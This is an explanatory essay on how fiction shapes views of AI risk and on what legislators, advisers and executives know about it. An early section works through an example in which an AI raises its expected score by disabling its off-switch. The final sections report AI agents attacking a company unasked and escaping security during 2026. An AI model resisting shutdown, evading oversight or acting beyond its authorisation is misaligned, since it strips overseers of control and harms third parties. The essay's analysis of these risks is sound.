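Defenders also suspect some critics' motives. The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, whose work Pintér summarises, interviewed scientists and policymakers, studied media coverage, and concluded that science fiction can serve scientists as an alibi. If the public is worried about a technology, scientists can blame films instead of discussing the worry, while happily accepting that science fiction inspires scientists. Kitzinger also pointed out that nobody knew quite how such films affect people's opinions, or whether viewers believe them. Her argument means that telling people their concern came from a film is a poor answer to it, though it doesn't show that the films are accurate.

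### Skynet, HAL 9000 and the Entity

The technical argument for loss of control does not depend on AI being malicious, conscious or housed in a robot. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute argues that an internet connection could be enough, because a superintelligent system could pay people or manipulate them into acting for it.

The argument also claims that very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Suppose a system scores 1 if it completes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.9 if it tries to disable the switch with a 10% chance that the operators notice and shut it down. So it has a higher expected score if it interferes, whether the task is curing malaria or counting paper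 clips.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that comes with one. This is a good reply to people who expect machines to become power-hungry the way humans do, but it doesn't answer the calculation above, which doesn't involve instinct. A better objection is that real models may not pursue a single score so relentlessly, though experts disagree about that.

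The Entity, a more recent villain than Skynet or HAL, appears in the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025. It is an American cyberweapon that escapes into the world's computer networks and eventually seizes control of nuclear arsenals. The table compares each plot with the argument.

| System | What happens in the story | The technical argument | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Officials connect it to nuclear weapons and remove human decisions | People must give a system the access it needs to do harm | Matches |
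| Skynet | It attacks when its operators try to pull the plug | Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown | Matches |
| Skynet | The trouble starts when it becomes self-aware | Capability matters, and consciousness doesn't | Misleads |
| Skynet | It fights with humanoid robots, and people can beat them | A system needs no body, and a far more capable one might not leave people a fair fight | Misleads |
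| HAL 9000 | In the novel, its orders to report accurately and to keep a secret conflict | A system can do harm because its makers gave it badly chosen goals | Matches |
| HAL 9000 | It hides what it knows about the plan to disconnect it | A dangerous system may evade oversight | Matches |
| HAL 9000 | One astronaut disconnects it by hand | Software can run as many copies in many places | Misleads |
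| The Entity | It works through networks, faked voices and human helpers | An internet connection may be enough | Matches |
| The Entity | Governments try to capture it for themselves | Competition gives people reasons to keep a dangerous system | Matches |
| The Entity | The heroes need its original source code to defeat it | Behaviour comes from training, and no known piece of code would reveal how to stop it | Misleads |

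Skynet's motive is the most disputed part. Eden describes Skynet as malevolent, and many AI researchers talk about the film in the same way. But skluug correctly points out that the script gives a different explanation. In the first film, a soldier from the future says that Skynet saw all people as a threat, and in the second it strikes back when its operators try to shut it down. Neither speech mentions hatred. However, the explanation takes up only a few lines, while Schwarzenegger's character spends most of the first film hunting a woman. Yglesias accepts that the relevant danger is almost entirely offscreen. Someone who saw the film once, 20 years ago, could easily remember a murderous robot and forget why anybody built the computer that sent it.

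HAL is the best guide to how things might go wrong, because nobody intended it to kill and its makers' instructions caused the conflict. Eden, who is generally critical of Hollywood, counts *2001* among the subtler and more rational portrayals. The Entity is the best guide to how a system might act, since it operates without a body. Neither film prepares an audience for a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another and there is no single moment to shut the system down.

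### The complaint about Terminator pictures

Many people who warn about AI catastrophe strongly dislike seeing the Terminator in coverage of the subject. Javorsky says that when the Future of Life Institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work included a Terminator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about superintelligence, complained in 2018 about journalists who insist on using Terminator pictures. The journalist Kelsey Piper told Yglesias in a 2021 podcast that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of robots that loathe humanity will naturally find the subject ridiculous.

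According to skluug, campaigners are wrong to deny that AI risk resembles *The Terminator*. People find the film silly partly because it is about an AI exterminating humanity, which is what campaigners are warning about. If campaigners say that the danger is nothing like the film and then describe something very like it, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. skluug thinks the honest answer is that the film's time travel is nonsense but the part about AI could happen.

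Avoiding the comparison can also distort the message. skluug cites a Vox article which argued that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the Terminator. The article drew on two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano, one of which involved AI systems seeking "influence", and took this to mean persuading people. Christiano later said that this was a mistake, and that control of the military was a central example of what he had meant.

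AI researchers who think the danger is imaginary also dislike the Terminator, because they fear that it makes the danger look real, whereas campaigners fear that it makes the danger look absurd. BBC News warned that films like it could create misplaced fears of an all-powerful AI, and quoted Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, as saying "that's not going to happen". He argued that progress was still confined to specific skills, which is no longer true. Yglesias takes such researchers' annoyance as a sign that the films work, but they could also be annoyed because the films are wrong. The Terminator may well make the danger look absurd to a civil servant and real to a teenager, but it probably can't do both to the same person.

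A photograph of a metal skull with red eyes is more misleading than the film itself. Viewers of the film at least hear that the military gave a computer control of its weapons and then panicked. The photograph leaves that out and shows only the robot's body, which is the most misleading part. An editor could reasonably drop the photograph and still mention the film.

### Stories in manifestos and laws

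The debate also includes stories other than films. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions have made stable and people act out in public. These visions rest on shared ideas about the kind of society that science and technology could bring about. An example would be the vision of a coming atomic age in a country that plans its budgets, schools and power stations around it.

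Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the idea to AI risk by comparing one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and wants governments to create a global "off switch" for its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem, and sees regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of existing systems, wants affected communities to shape technology and to be able to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three camps, despite their disagreements, treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their particular remedy. They would prefer rules that governments adjust as they see what AI systems do.

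This reading is a little harsh. A doctor who says that an infection will spread without treatment isn't a fatalist, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning is conditional in the same way. Jasanoff's definition concerns futures that people want, so it fits a prediction of extinction rather loosely.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for these visions in policy. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, applied special duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They think this threshold reflects an assumption that more computing power means more danger. But officials may have chosen computing power simply because they could measure it. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't show how such ideas reach policymakers, so their evidence is a resemblance between the texts and the laws.

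Their comparison undermines the hope that leaders would see AI clearly if they forgot about films. A minister who had never heard of Skynet would still meet Andreessen's story of abundance or the institute's story of extinction, each told by people with their own aims. Andreessen's manifesto even uses the Terminator, along with Frankenstein's monster, to portray cautious people as backward, which is how campaigners fear the image will be used.

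### Evidence that would settle it

Critics need to show that films change what people look for when judging AI. Researchers could show *The Terminator* to some volunteers and an unrelated film to others. A few months later, they could describe two systems to both groups, a menacing humanoid robot that its owner can easily switch off and a dull accounting program that has copied itself to an outside server and sent its operators false reports. If the *Terminator* group worried more about the robot and less about the program than the other group did, the critics would have a strong case. The defenders would have a strong case if the *Terminator* group was better at seeing the problem with the program.

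Measuring fear alone wouldn't show whether science fiction helps or distorts judgement about AI, because a film can frighten people without teaching them anything, true or false. Critics also tend to compare a film's viewers with people who have read the research, which is unfair because most viewers would otherwise have read nothing about AI.

Settling the dispute about leaders would take other evidence. Bills that defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or human shape would support the critics, as would interviews that traced a minister's mistake to a film. Some of the people ControlAI briefed in Britain assumed that a dangerous system would have to be conscious or evil, but García Martínez doesn't report where they got the idea. The best evidence for the defenders would be a case in which an official saw a film, asked experts whether its events could happen, and then fixed a real weakness.

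The answer may also differ between audiences. Pintér concludes from the existing studies that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects on the public depend heavily on context.

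## What politicians know about AI risk

Most evidence about politicians' understanding of AI is indirect. Researchers and reporters have asked politicians how well informed they feel and whether they use AI, and have studied what they say in hearings. The most direct method would be to ask them questions about AI that have correct answers, but no survey of legislators that did so has turned up in English-language sources.

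### How well informed politicians feel

The largest survey is of American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and another 504 in spring 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls American officials, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The second wave used a fresh sample, so it can't show whether individual officials changed their minds. The survey did not include state and federal politicians, whose powers are very different from those of a county, which might buy software for its police but doesn't decide whether a company may release a new model.

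Across both years, 30% of the officials agreed that they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, and 52% disagreed (another passage of the paper gives 54%). They were judging their knowledge against the needs of their own jobs, so a councillor who felt informed enough to choose a chatbot for parking enquiries could agree without having heard of loss of control. Many also had little reason to learn, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years.

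Officials were also unsure about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. 26% answered "I don't know" about whether it would increase international conflicts, and 24% did so about the probability of a war between great powers. The rate was 20–22% for the American economy, and for bias and inequality in the official's own community. The paper contradicts itself about whether the questions on national and international effects offered this answer, so the rates for those questions need some caution. But "I don't know" is often the right answer to such questions. Hatz and colleagues point out that most policymakers have no training in forecasting, and that experts struggle with such predictions too.

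The survey covered 17 possible effects of AI, not including loss of control. Most local officials expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). The survey is decent evidence of which everyday and political harms they feared, but it doesn't show whether they had considered more extreme ones.

The biggest change between the two waves was in support for government regulation of AI, which rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Sampling error on a difference like that is about 6 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, but the difference between those two rises was not statistically significant in the paper's analysis.

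The survey gives only weak support for the idea that officials learned about AI from ChatGPT and then wanted rules. The share of officials expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be bad did rise from 35% to 55%. But their expectations about the 17 specific effects barely changed, and Hatz and colleagues saw no sign that the attention to AI had made officials feel better prepared. Democrats and Republicans also expected broadly similar effects but disagreed about what the government should do, which suggests that the parties differ mainly in how they feel about regulation rather than in what they believe about AI.

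Across both waves, 64% of officials supported regulation and only 30% felt adequately informed, so at least 34% supported regulation without feeling informed. They may or may not have been right to support it, but they evidently agreed with Pallone's office that people can see the need for rules without much expertise.

Members of Congress have rated themselves too, though much less systematically. In spring 2023, reporters for Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem* asked a handful of them to rate their understanding of AI from one to ten. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, chose 1.5. Representative Don Bacon, who had read a couple of books on AI, chose five, and Representative Mark Takano five or six. Representative Nancy Mace chose eight or nine.

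Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, also chose five, and said there was a lot he didn't know. He may well have known more than Mace but graded himself against a harder standard. Someone who has written software has some idea of how much there is to know about AI, and people who have read only a little about it may overestimate their knowledge. The grades date from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, so they are a poor guide to what politicians know now.

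Britain has a slightly better survey from the same period. In May 2023, YouGov polled 108 members of Parliament for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, and 44% were optimistic about the technology. With so few respondents, the true share of MPs who felt they understood these implications could plausibly have been from 16% to 30%. A general election in 2024 then replaced about half of the House of Commons.

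The MPs had even less faith in the regulators than in themselves. Carter reported in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 69% were not confident that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI. This weakens the argument that legislators can leave the details to specialists, because most MPs at the time didn't think the specialists were in place. The poll also found that although more MPs were optimistic than pessimistic, 45% thought AI was developing too fast, and 60% put safety first in its rollout, compared with 14% who put innovation and growth first.

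A fair number of MPs had no firm view on particular uses of AI. In Carter's second article, *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, 23% were neutral or didn't know about accepting AI decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums, and 32% were neutral or didn't know about letting AI remove harmful content. Carter suggests a lack of understanding as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that the question is hard, because how comfortable someone should be with automated moderation depends on how often it makes mistakes and who hears the appeals, and a pollster's one-line question doesn't include either detail.

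Surveys of legislators outside the United States and Britain are scarce. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, has described one from Zambia, where the National Assembly sent a questionnaire to all its members and staff before designing a training course. According to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), 59% of respondents indicated an understanding of the ethical issues around AI and 47% of the privacy concerns, while 92% wanted continuous training. The assembly also found "widespread misconceptions", but the IPU's summary doesn't list them or explain how the assembly detected them. The summary also doesn't separate politicians' answers from those of clerks and technicians.

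Larger international questionnaires cover parliaments as institutions, so they don't measure what individual members know about AI risks such as biological weapons. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025) has 77 questions for each parliament about its technology, and the parliament's IT department often fills it in. The *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, which brings together the EU's national parliaments, has a chapter on how parliaments use AI tools, based on answers the parliaments supplied.

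ControlAI estimates that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians it briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. The estimate is based on the campaigners' impression from meetings, so it avoids the problem of politicians understating or overstating their own knowledge. But the campaigners have a reason to find gaps in knowledge that their briefings can fill.

### Whether they use AI

Reporters can more easily find out whether politicians use AI. In September 2026, Otterbein and colleagues at Axios found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never or rarely used it. They include Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee and answered "Heavens no". Senator James Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, doesn't use it personally. Neither does Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees federal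 spending, who said she needed a "primer" on the subject. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI.

Other members were astonished, including Senator John Hickenlooper, who said that he used AI for everything and couldn't believe that any senator didn't. Representative Bobby Scott uses it every day, and Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Hickenlooper, Scott and Beyer are all in their seventies, although Axios blamed an ageing Congress in its headline. Johnson is 54, and Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky, who reads AI summaries in search results but otherwise doesn't use AI, is 48.

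These interviews can't show how common non-users are. Two dozen people are only about 4% of the 535 voting members of Congress and 50 state governors, and reporters tend to write up the most striking answers. But one Republican senator anonymously told Axios that the number of colleagues who use AI is "not very high".

It is also unclear what politicians count as using AI. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse didn't think he used it, but then mentioned the AI answers that come up when he searches Google. Senator Susan Collins said it occasionally pops up on her phone. Both were presumably thinking of chatbots. YouGov's poll of British MPs, by contrast, counted email spam filtering as a use of AI, and by that definition nearly every legislator with an email account would have used it.

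Some politicians may use AI more than they admit. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden looked for signs of undisclosed AI writing in parliamentary texts. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reported that at least 10% of the Swedish parliament's texts from 2025–26 contained an AI-generated paragraph. Aides may well have produced some of those paragraphs, so the figure applies to politicians' offices more than to the politicians themselves. Politicians also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, since only 4% of people in an official British survey in June 2026 said they would trust AI to make decisions in government.

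Using AI does teach people something about its risks. For *Artificial intelligence comes to the National Assembly* (2026), the Azerbaijani news site Modern.az asked deputies about their use of AI. The headline included one user's complaint about asking a question and getting a wrong answer. Anyone who has had that experience knows that chatbots make things up, and will probably remember it better than a warning in a briefing paper.

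The lesson is limited, though. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* describes how Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions, then had to add safeguards after PoliticsHome got it to produce some odd replies. Sewards was one of Parliament's keenest AI users, yet he released the system before anyone had found out how it behaved when a stranger tried to provoke bad answers. Software companies with far more money and staff have made the same mistake.

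Politicians learn even less about the most serious risks from ordinary use, because a senator who asks a chatbot to summarise a bill never sees what the model can do without its filters. Senator Tim Kaine doesn't deliberately use AI but says he has read a lot about it, so he could easily know more about those risks than a colleague who uses a chatbot every day.

An Ohio poll shows that politicians can use AI a lot and still not know what to do about it. In March 2026, the Gongwer-Werth poll, a regular anonymous survey of the state's legislators, included six questions about AI and got 40 replies. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient. But 38% were undecided about whether the state government should use more of it, and 39% about whether pupils should use it for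 schoolwork.

The Ohio legislators who replied split by party on who should regulate AI. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to do it and 7% the states, compared with 28% and 40% of Republicans. Another 8% of Republicans wanted no regulation. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% would be one person and the 8% two. Ohio has 132 state legislators, and the 92 who didn't reply may have been less interested in AI.

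None of the poll's questions had a correct answer. Whether Washington or Columbus should regulate AI is partly a matter of political principle, and a legislator who is undecided about it may understand AI well. The IPU's definition of AI literacy makes this kind of evidence harder to interpret because it combines the abilities to understand AI, evaluate it critically and interact with it effectively. The Ohio legislators could score well on interaction, but the poll provides no evidence of how well they understand AI or evaluate it critically.

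### What they say in hearings

Hearings offer evidence of what politicians know besides their own self-assessments. In June 2025, a House committee on competition with China's Communist Party held a hearing on AI. According to the transcript (US Congress, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described the clip as showing the last humans fighting a rogue AI army. He then defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention.

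The definition is sound enough, because it concerns what a system can do rather than consciousness or malice. But Krishnamoorthi moved straight on to China's push to dominate AGI and the surveillance and suppression that would follow. An AI system that nobody controls is a separate danger from one that a hostile government controls. Beating China to AGI might help with the second danger, but it would not reduce the first and could make it worse if haste led to less testing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Krishnamoorthi also said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it is known to be safe, and that he announced a bill to that effect.

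Other members asked more specific questions. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi picked out Representative Nathaniel Moran, who asked about the surprises that could follow if AI automated AI research, and Representative Neal Dunn, who asked about an Anthropic paper. Transformer wrote that members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody in Congress knows anything about the subject.

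What members of Congress say at AI hearings isn't evidence of what the typical member knows, because those who speak sit on the relevant committee and have chosen to attend, and their staff usually draft the questions. A good question about a paper shows that somebody in the office has read it, which may be almost as useful for lawmaking as the member having read it. Members also learn from the witnesses. Representative Jill Tokuda told one of them, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. Either Beall had convinced her or she already agreed with him, but in both cases she could still know very little about how such a system would come about.

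In *Navigating the AI frontier* (2023), Chiappetta analysed transcripts from the European Parliament's special committee on AI to see how members understood bias and discrimination, before the EU's AI Act became law. Goldmann and Plümer studied the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that its stories about AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT came out. Throughout that period, the Parliament expressed confidence that coordinated rules could govern AI, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research centre where Goldmann works.

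That result has at least two possible explanations. Members may have understood the issues well enough by 2020 that a popular chatbot didn't change their views, or they may have failed to update their views when the technology changed. The texts alone can't show which is correct, because parliamentary documents are negotiated and record only what members could agree to say. They would contain little evidence of a member's private belief that AI was ungovernable.

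### What their advisers know

If legislators rely on advisers, the advisers' knowledge matters as much as the legislators' own. For *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Americans with scientific or technical degrees whose jobs involve AI policy. They recruited most participants through the alumni of a science policy fellowship and through personal referrals. Each interview took 60 to 90 minutes and included a question about whether the participant knew of any current policy efforts to ensure that AI is ethical.

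Only nine of the 15 interviewees named a specific policy or described one clearly enough for the researchers to identify it. Together they mentioned 21 policies, but one person mentioned ten of them, and 14 came up in only one interview. One interviewee, who worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, hoped that NIST would set up a framework for thinking about AI, although it had already published one.

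Only one interviewee mentioned a bill in Congress, which would have stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Its sponsors included Beyer and Lieu. (So at about the time that Lieu gave himself five out of ten, he was working on a law against the very decision that creates Skynet.)

These were people with technical training who dealt with AI policy at work, and their knowledge of the controls was patchy outside their own agencies. The average legislator is unlikely to do better. But the interviews measured what people could recall on the spot, and recalling a document's name is harder than recognising it. Someone who forgets what a framework is called may still understand the risks it covers, which the researchers didn't ask about. All the interviews also took place before October 2023, and the United States had much less AI policy then. An adviser today has many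 more laws and orders to know about, but has also had three years to learn them.

### Tests on other subjects

Pollsters have given British MPs short tests on other subjects, so the lack of one on AI isn't because politicians always refuse. *Behind the numbers* (Masters) describes two surveys of MPs' grasp of statistics. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) reports on a survey of MPs about a finding that the UN's climate panel had publicised heavily the year before.

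| Question | Survey | Correct answer | MPs who got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of two heads in two tosses of a coin | 2011, 97 MPs | 25% | 40% |
| The same question | 2021–22, 101 MPs | 25% | 52% |
| The mean of the die rolls 1, 3, 4, 1 and 6 | 2021–22, 101 MPs | 3 | 64% |
| The chance that you have a virus after a positive test, if 1 in 1,000 uninfected people test positive | 2021–22, 101 MPs | Not enough information | 16% |
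| The year by which global emissions must peak to limit warming to 1.5°C | 2023, 100 MPs | 2025 | 15% |

The 2011 survey also asked MPs how confident they were with numbers. Ipsos' *Use of data and statistics* reports that 77% said they were confident but only 40% got the coin question right, so at least 37% were confident and got it wrong. BBC's *What happened when MPs took a maths exam* reports that 77% of Labour MPs and 47% of Conservatives answered incorrectly, although 76% of the Conservatives felt confident. The public did worse in an earlier poll, with only 30% getting the same question right.

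AI legislation raises a problem similar to the virus question. Suppose a company's filter catches every dangerous request to its chatbot and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless requests. If ten requests in a million are dangerous, the filter will flag those ten and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. A legislator deciding whether companies must report every flagged user to the police therefore needs to ask how common dangerous requests are. Judging by the answers to the virus question, about five in six MPs might not think to ask this.

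On the climate question, 15% of MPs answered correctly, slightly fewer than the roughly 17% expected from blind guessing among the six years offered. The public did about as badly. Labour MPs did better than Conservatives, at 27% against just under 9%, though both groups were small. Britain's Parliament had declared a climate emergency in 2019, before any other national parliament, and Kenny and Geese chose Britain partly because its MPs were especially likely to know the answer. A legislature can be very concerned about a risk and pass demanding laws on it while most of its members don't know one of the main facts.

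Kenny and Geese caution against concluding too much from one question, since MPs may have known other things about the climate that mattered more, and some may have known the panel's finding but disbelieved it. The result also does not show that MPs would do equally badly on AI.

### Why self-ratings can't fill the gap

In the absence of a better measure, self-rated knowledge would be a reasonable substitute if people who feel informed reliably know more than people who don't, but nobody has checked this for politicians and AI. Suppose that 30% of a legislature feels informed. If 40% of that group and 20% of everyone else would pass a test, then 26% of the legislature would pass. If the figures were 90% and 50%, then 62% would pass. The survey of local officials is consistent with both results.

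Assuming that politicians always overrate themselves would not correct the error either. MPs overrated their grasp of statistics, but most politicians have rated their understanding of AI rather low. Some of them may be right, and others may just be modest, or have noticed that AI experts disagree and concluded that nobody is adequately informed. Politicians can also safely admit to not understanding AI, since most voters don't understand it either, whereas an MP who admits to being bad with numbers will face criticism at the next budget.

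Self-ratings also miss the errors that matter most. A legislator who believes that engineers write a chatbot's behaviour line by line mistakes this belief for knowledge, and someone with several such beliefs will feel well informed. A good briefing might make them feel less informed, although they would know more.

A proper test of what politicians know about AI risk would need questions whose answers experts agree on. That excludes the most dramatic question, whether AI will kill us. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told lawmakers at an April 2026 gathering publicised by the Office of Representative Min that he didn't think it would, but plenty of serious researchers think it might. A legislator couldn't fairly be marked wrong for agreeing with either side, but could fairly be asked whether experts disagree.

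Many other questions do have answers. To test legislators' understanding of the mechanism, researchers could ask whether a company can stop a model from deceiving people by deleting the code that makes it do so (it can't). On harms, they could ask whether an AI model has ever broken into a real company's systems during a safety test (several have). On controls, they could ask whether American federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release (it doesn't). If researchers also asked legislators in the same survey how well informed they felt, they could compare those ratings with the test scores.

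Masters warns that a short test is hard to build even for statistics, because a few questions can't show whether someone can think through an unfamiliar case. A test on AI would also go out of date. In June 2026, a European legislator would have been correct to say that the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems would start that August, but by the end of July the start date had been pushed back by more than a year.

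## What executives know about AI risk

EY, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, surveyed senior executives at big companies twice in 2025, and the second survey included a short test on AI with right and wrong answers. No pollster seems to have tested legislators this way. Several heads of the few companies that build the most advanced models have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, so they clearly know of the danger, but it is unclear whether knowing about it makes them hold back.

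### A test for executives who use AI

EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) describes the first survey, of 975 executives in March and April 2025. The second survey, in August and September, also covered 975 executives, but in 11 senior roles instead of seven, according to Insurance Journal. Both surveys covered 21 countries and companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Everyone who answered had some responsibility for AI, so executives in general probably know less.

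In a test reported in EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, only 12% of executives correctly matched all five AI-related risks to the appropriate controls, such as having a person check a chatbot's answers before customers see them. EY's account of the results doesn't list the risks or controls, so outsiders can't tell how hard the questions were or whether other experts would agree with the marking.

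| Role | Got all five right | Average score per question that would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information and technology officers | About 25% | 76% |
| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% | 68% |
| All executives | 12% | 65% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% | 64% |
| Chief executives and chief operating officers | 6% | 57% |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% | 50% |

The 12% may be less bad than it sounds, because one wrong answer was enough to fail. The last column assumes that everyone in a role had the same chance on each question and that the five answers were independent, so a 65% chance on each question gives about a 12% chance of getting all five right. The real average score could be anywhere from 12%, if the 88% who failed got nothing right, to 82%, if each of them missed only one question.

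EY emphasized the chief risk officers' 11% because they are ultimately responsible for AI risks. If there were equal numbers in each role, about 89 were chief risk officers, and 11% of them is ten people. That isn't evidence that they know less than their colleagues, though it is a little alarming that they don't clearly know more. The gap between chief executives and technology chiefs is too wide to be due to chance.

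EY also linked poor knowledge to losses, though its evidence concerns the controls companies had in place, not what their executives knew. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had, on average, 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less. The companies with the biggest losses may simply use AI the most.

The harms companies most often reported were breaches of AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). These are ordinary business problems, and an executive could know how to deal with all of them without having thought about loss of control over AI.

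### Worry without knowledge

Executives in the first survey were about half as worried as consumers. For example, 58% of consumers but only 23% of executives were concerned that organisations would fail to hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI. EY took the consumer figures from a separate study, so differences in method may explain some of the gap. Executives had an obvious reason to think well of organisations like their own, but consumers may also worry too much. The 63% of executives who thought their views on AI were well aligned with consumers' views were more clearly mistaken.

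Chief executives were more worried than their colleagues, with an average level of concern of 38%, compared with 23–28% in the other roles and 53% among consumers. They were also the least likely to say that their company had strong controls. Yet they were among the worst at choosing controls in the later test. Different people answered the two surveys, but the pattern makes sense because chief executives take the blame when an AI system fails and usually leave the choice of safeguards to others.

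Executives can also know the right controls without knowing what is happening in their own company. In the second survey, about two-thirds of companies let employees build their own AI agents. Only 60% of those companies had formal company-wide rules, and only half had a clear view of what employees were building. Among the companies that banned the practice, 12% said they couldn't see whether employees were doing it anyway.

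EY sells advice on AI governance, and it concluded from these results that companies should train their executives and strengthen their controls. Like ControlAI, it benefits from finding gaps in leaders' knowledge. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but EY also chose the questions, how to score the answers and which result to put in the headline.

### What directors know

A company's board oversees its executives, so directors need to know enough about AI to question them. Deloitte, another big four firm that sells advice on AI, surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives for *Governance of AI* (2025), again using self-ratings rather than a test. About two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous edition.

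Company filings are weak evidence of what executives know about AI risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of the large American companies in that index had disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Directors probably thought about AI more often over that period. But lawyers write these disclosures, partly to protect the company from shareholders who might sue over a risk it left out. Once most competitors mention AI, a lawyer will add a paragraph about it whether or not any director understands it.

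American law doesn't require directors to be experts. In 2019, Delaware's highest court let a shareholder's case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to set up such a system, but they don't need expertise in food safety themselves. A board that took the same approach to AI would make sure it received reports of incidents. That would demand less of directors than passing EY's test, and it might be more useful.

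OpenAI's history casts doubt on one British parliamentarian's confidence that a board would stop a dangerous system. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week. The board hadn't accused him of building an unsafe model, so this wasn't a direct test. But directors who couldn't enforce a dismissal would probably also struggle to stop a profitable product.

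### The builders' warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of academics. The statement gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how extinction would happen, and doesn't commit its signatories to any action.

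Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. None of those three chief executives signed it. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later.

The warnings became more practical in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. That summer, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and OpenAI paused frontier training. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's security upgrades had proved insufficient,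 and the company paused training again in September.

Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal fanatically. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

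### The proposals of November 2026

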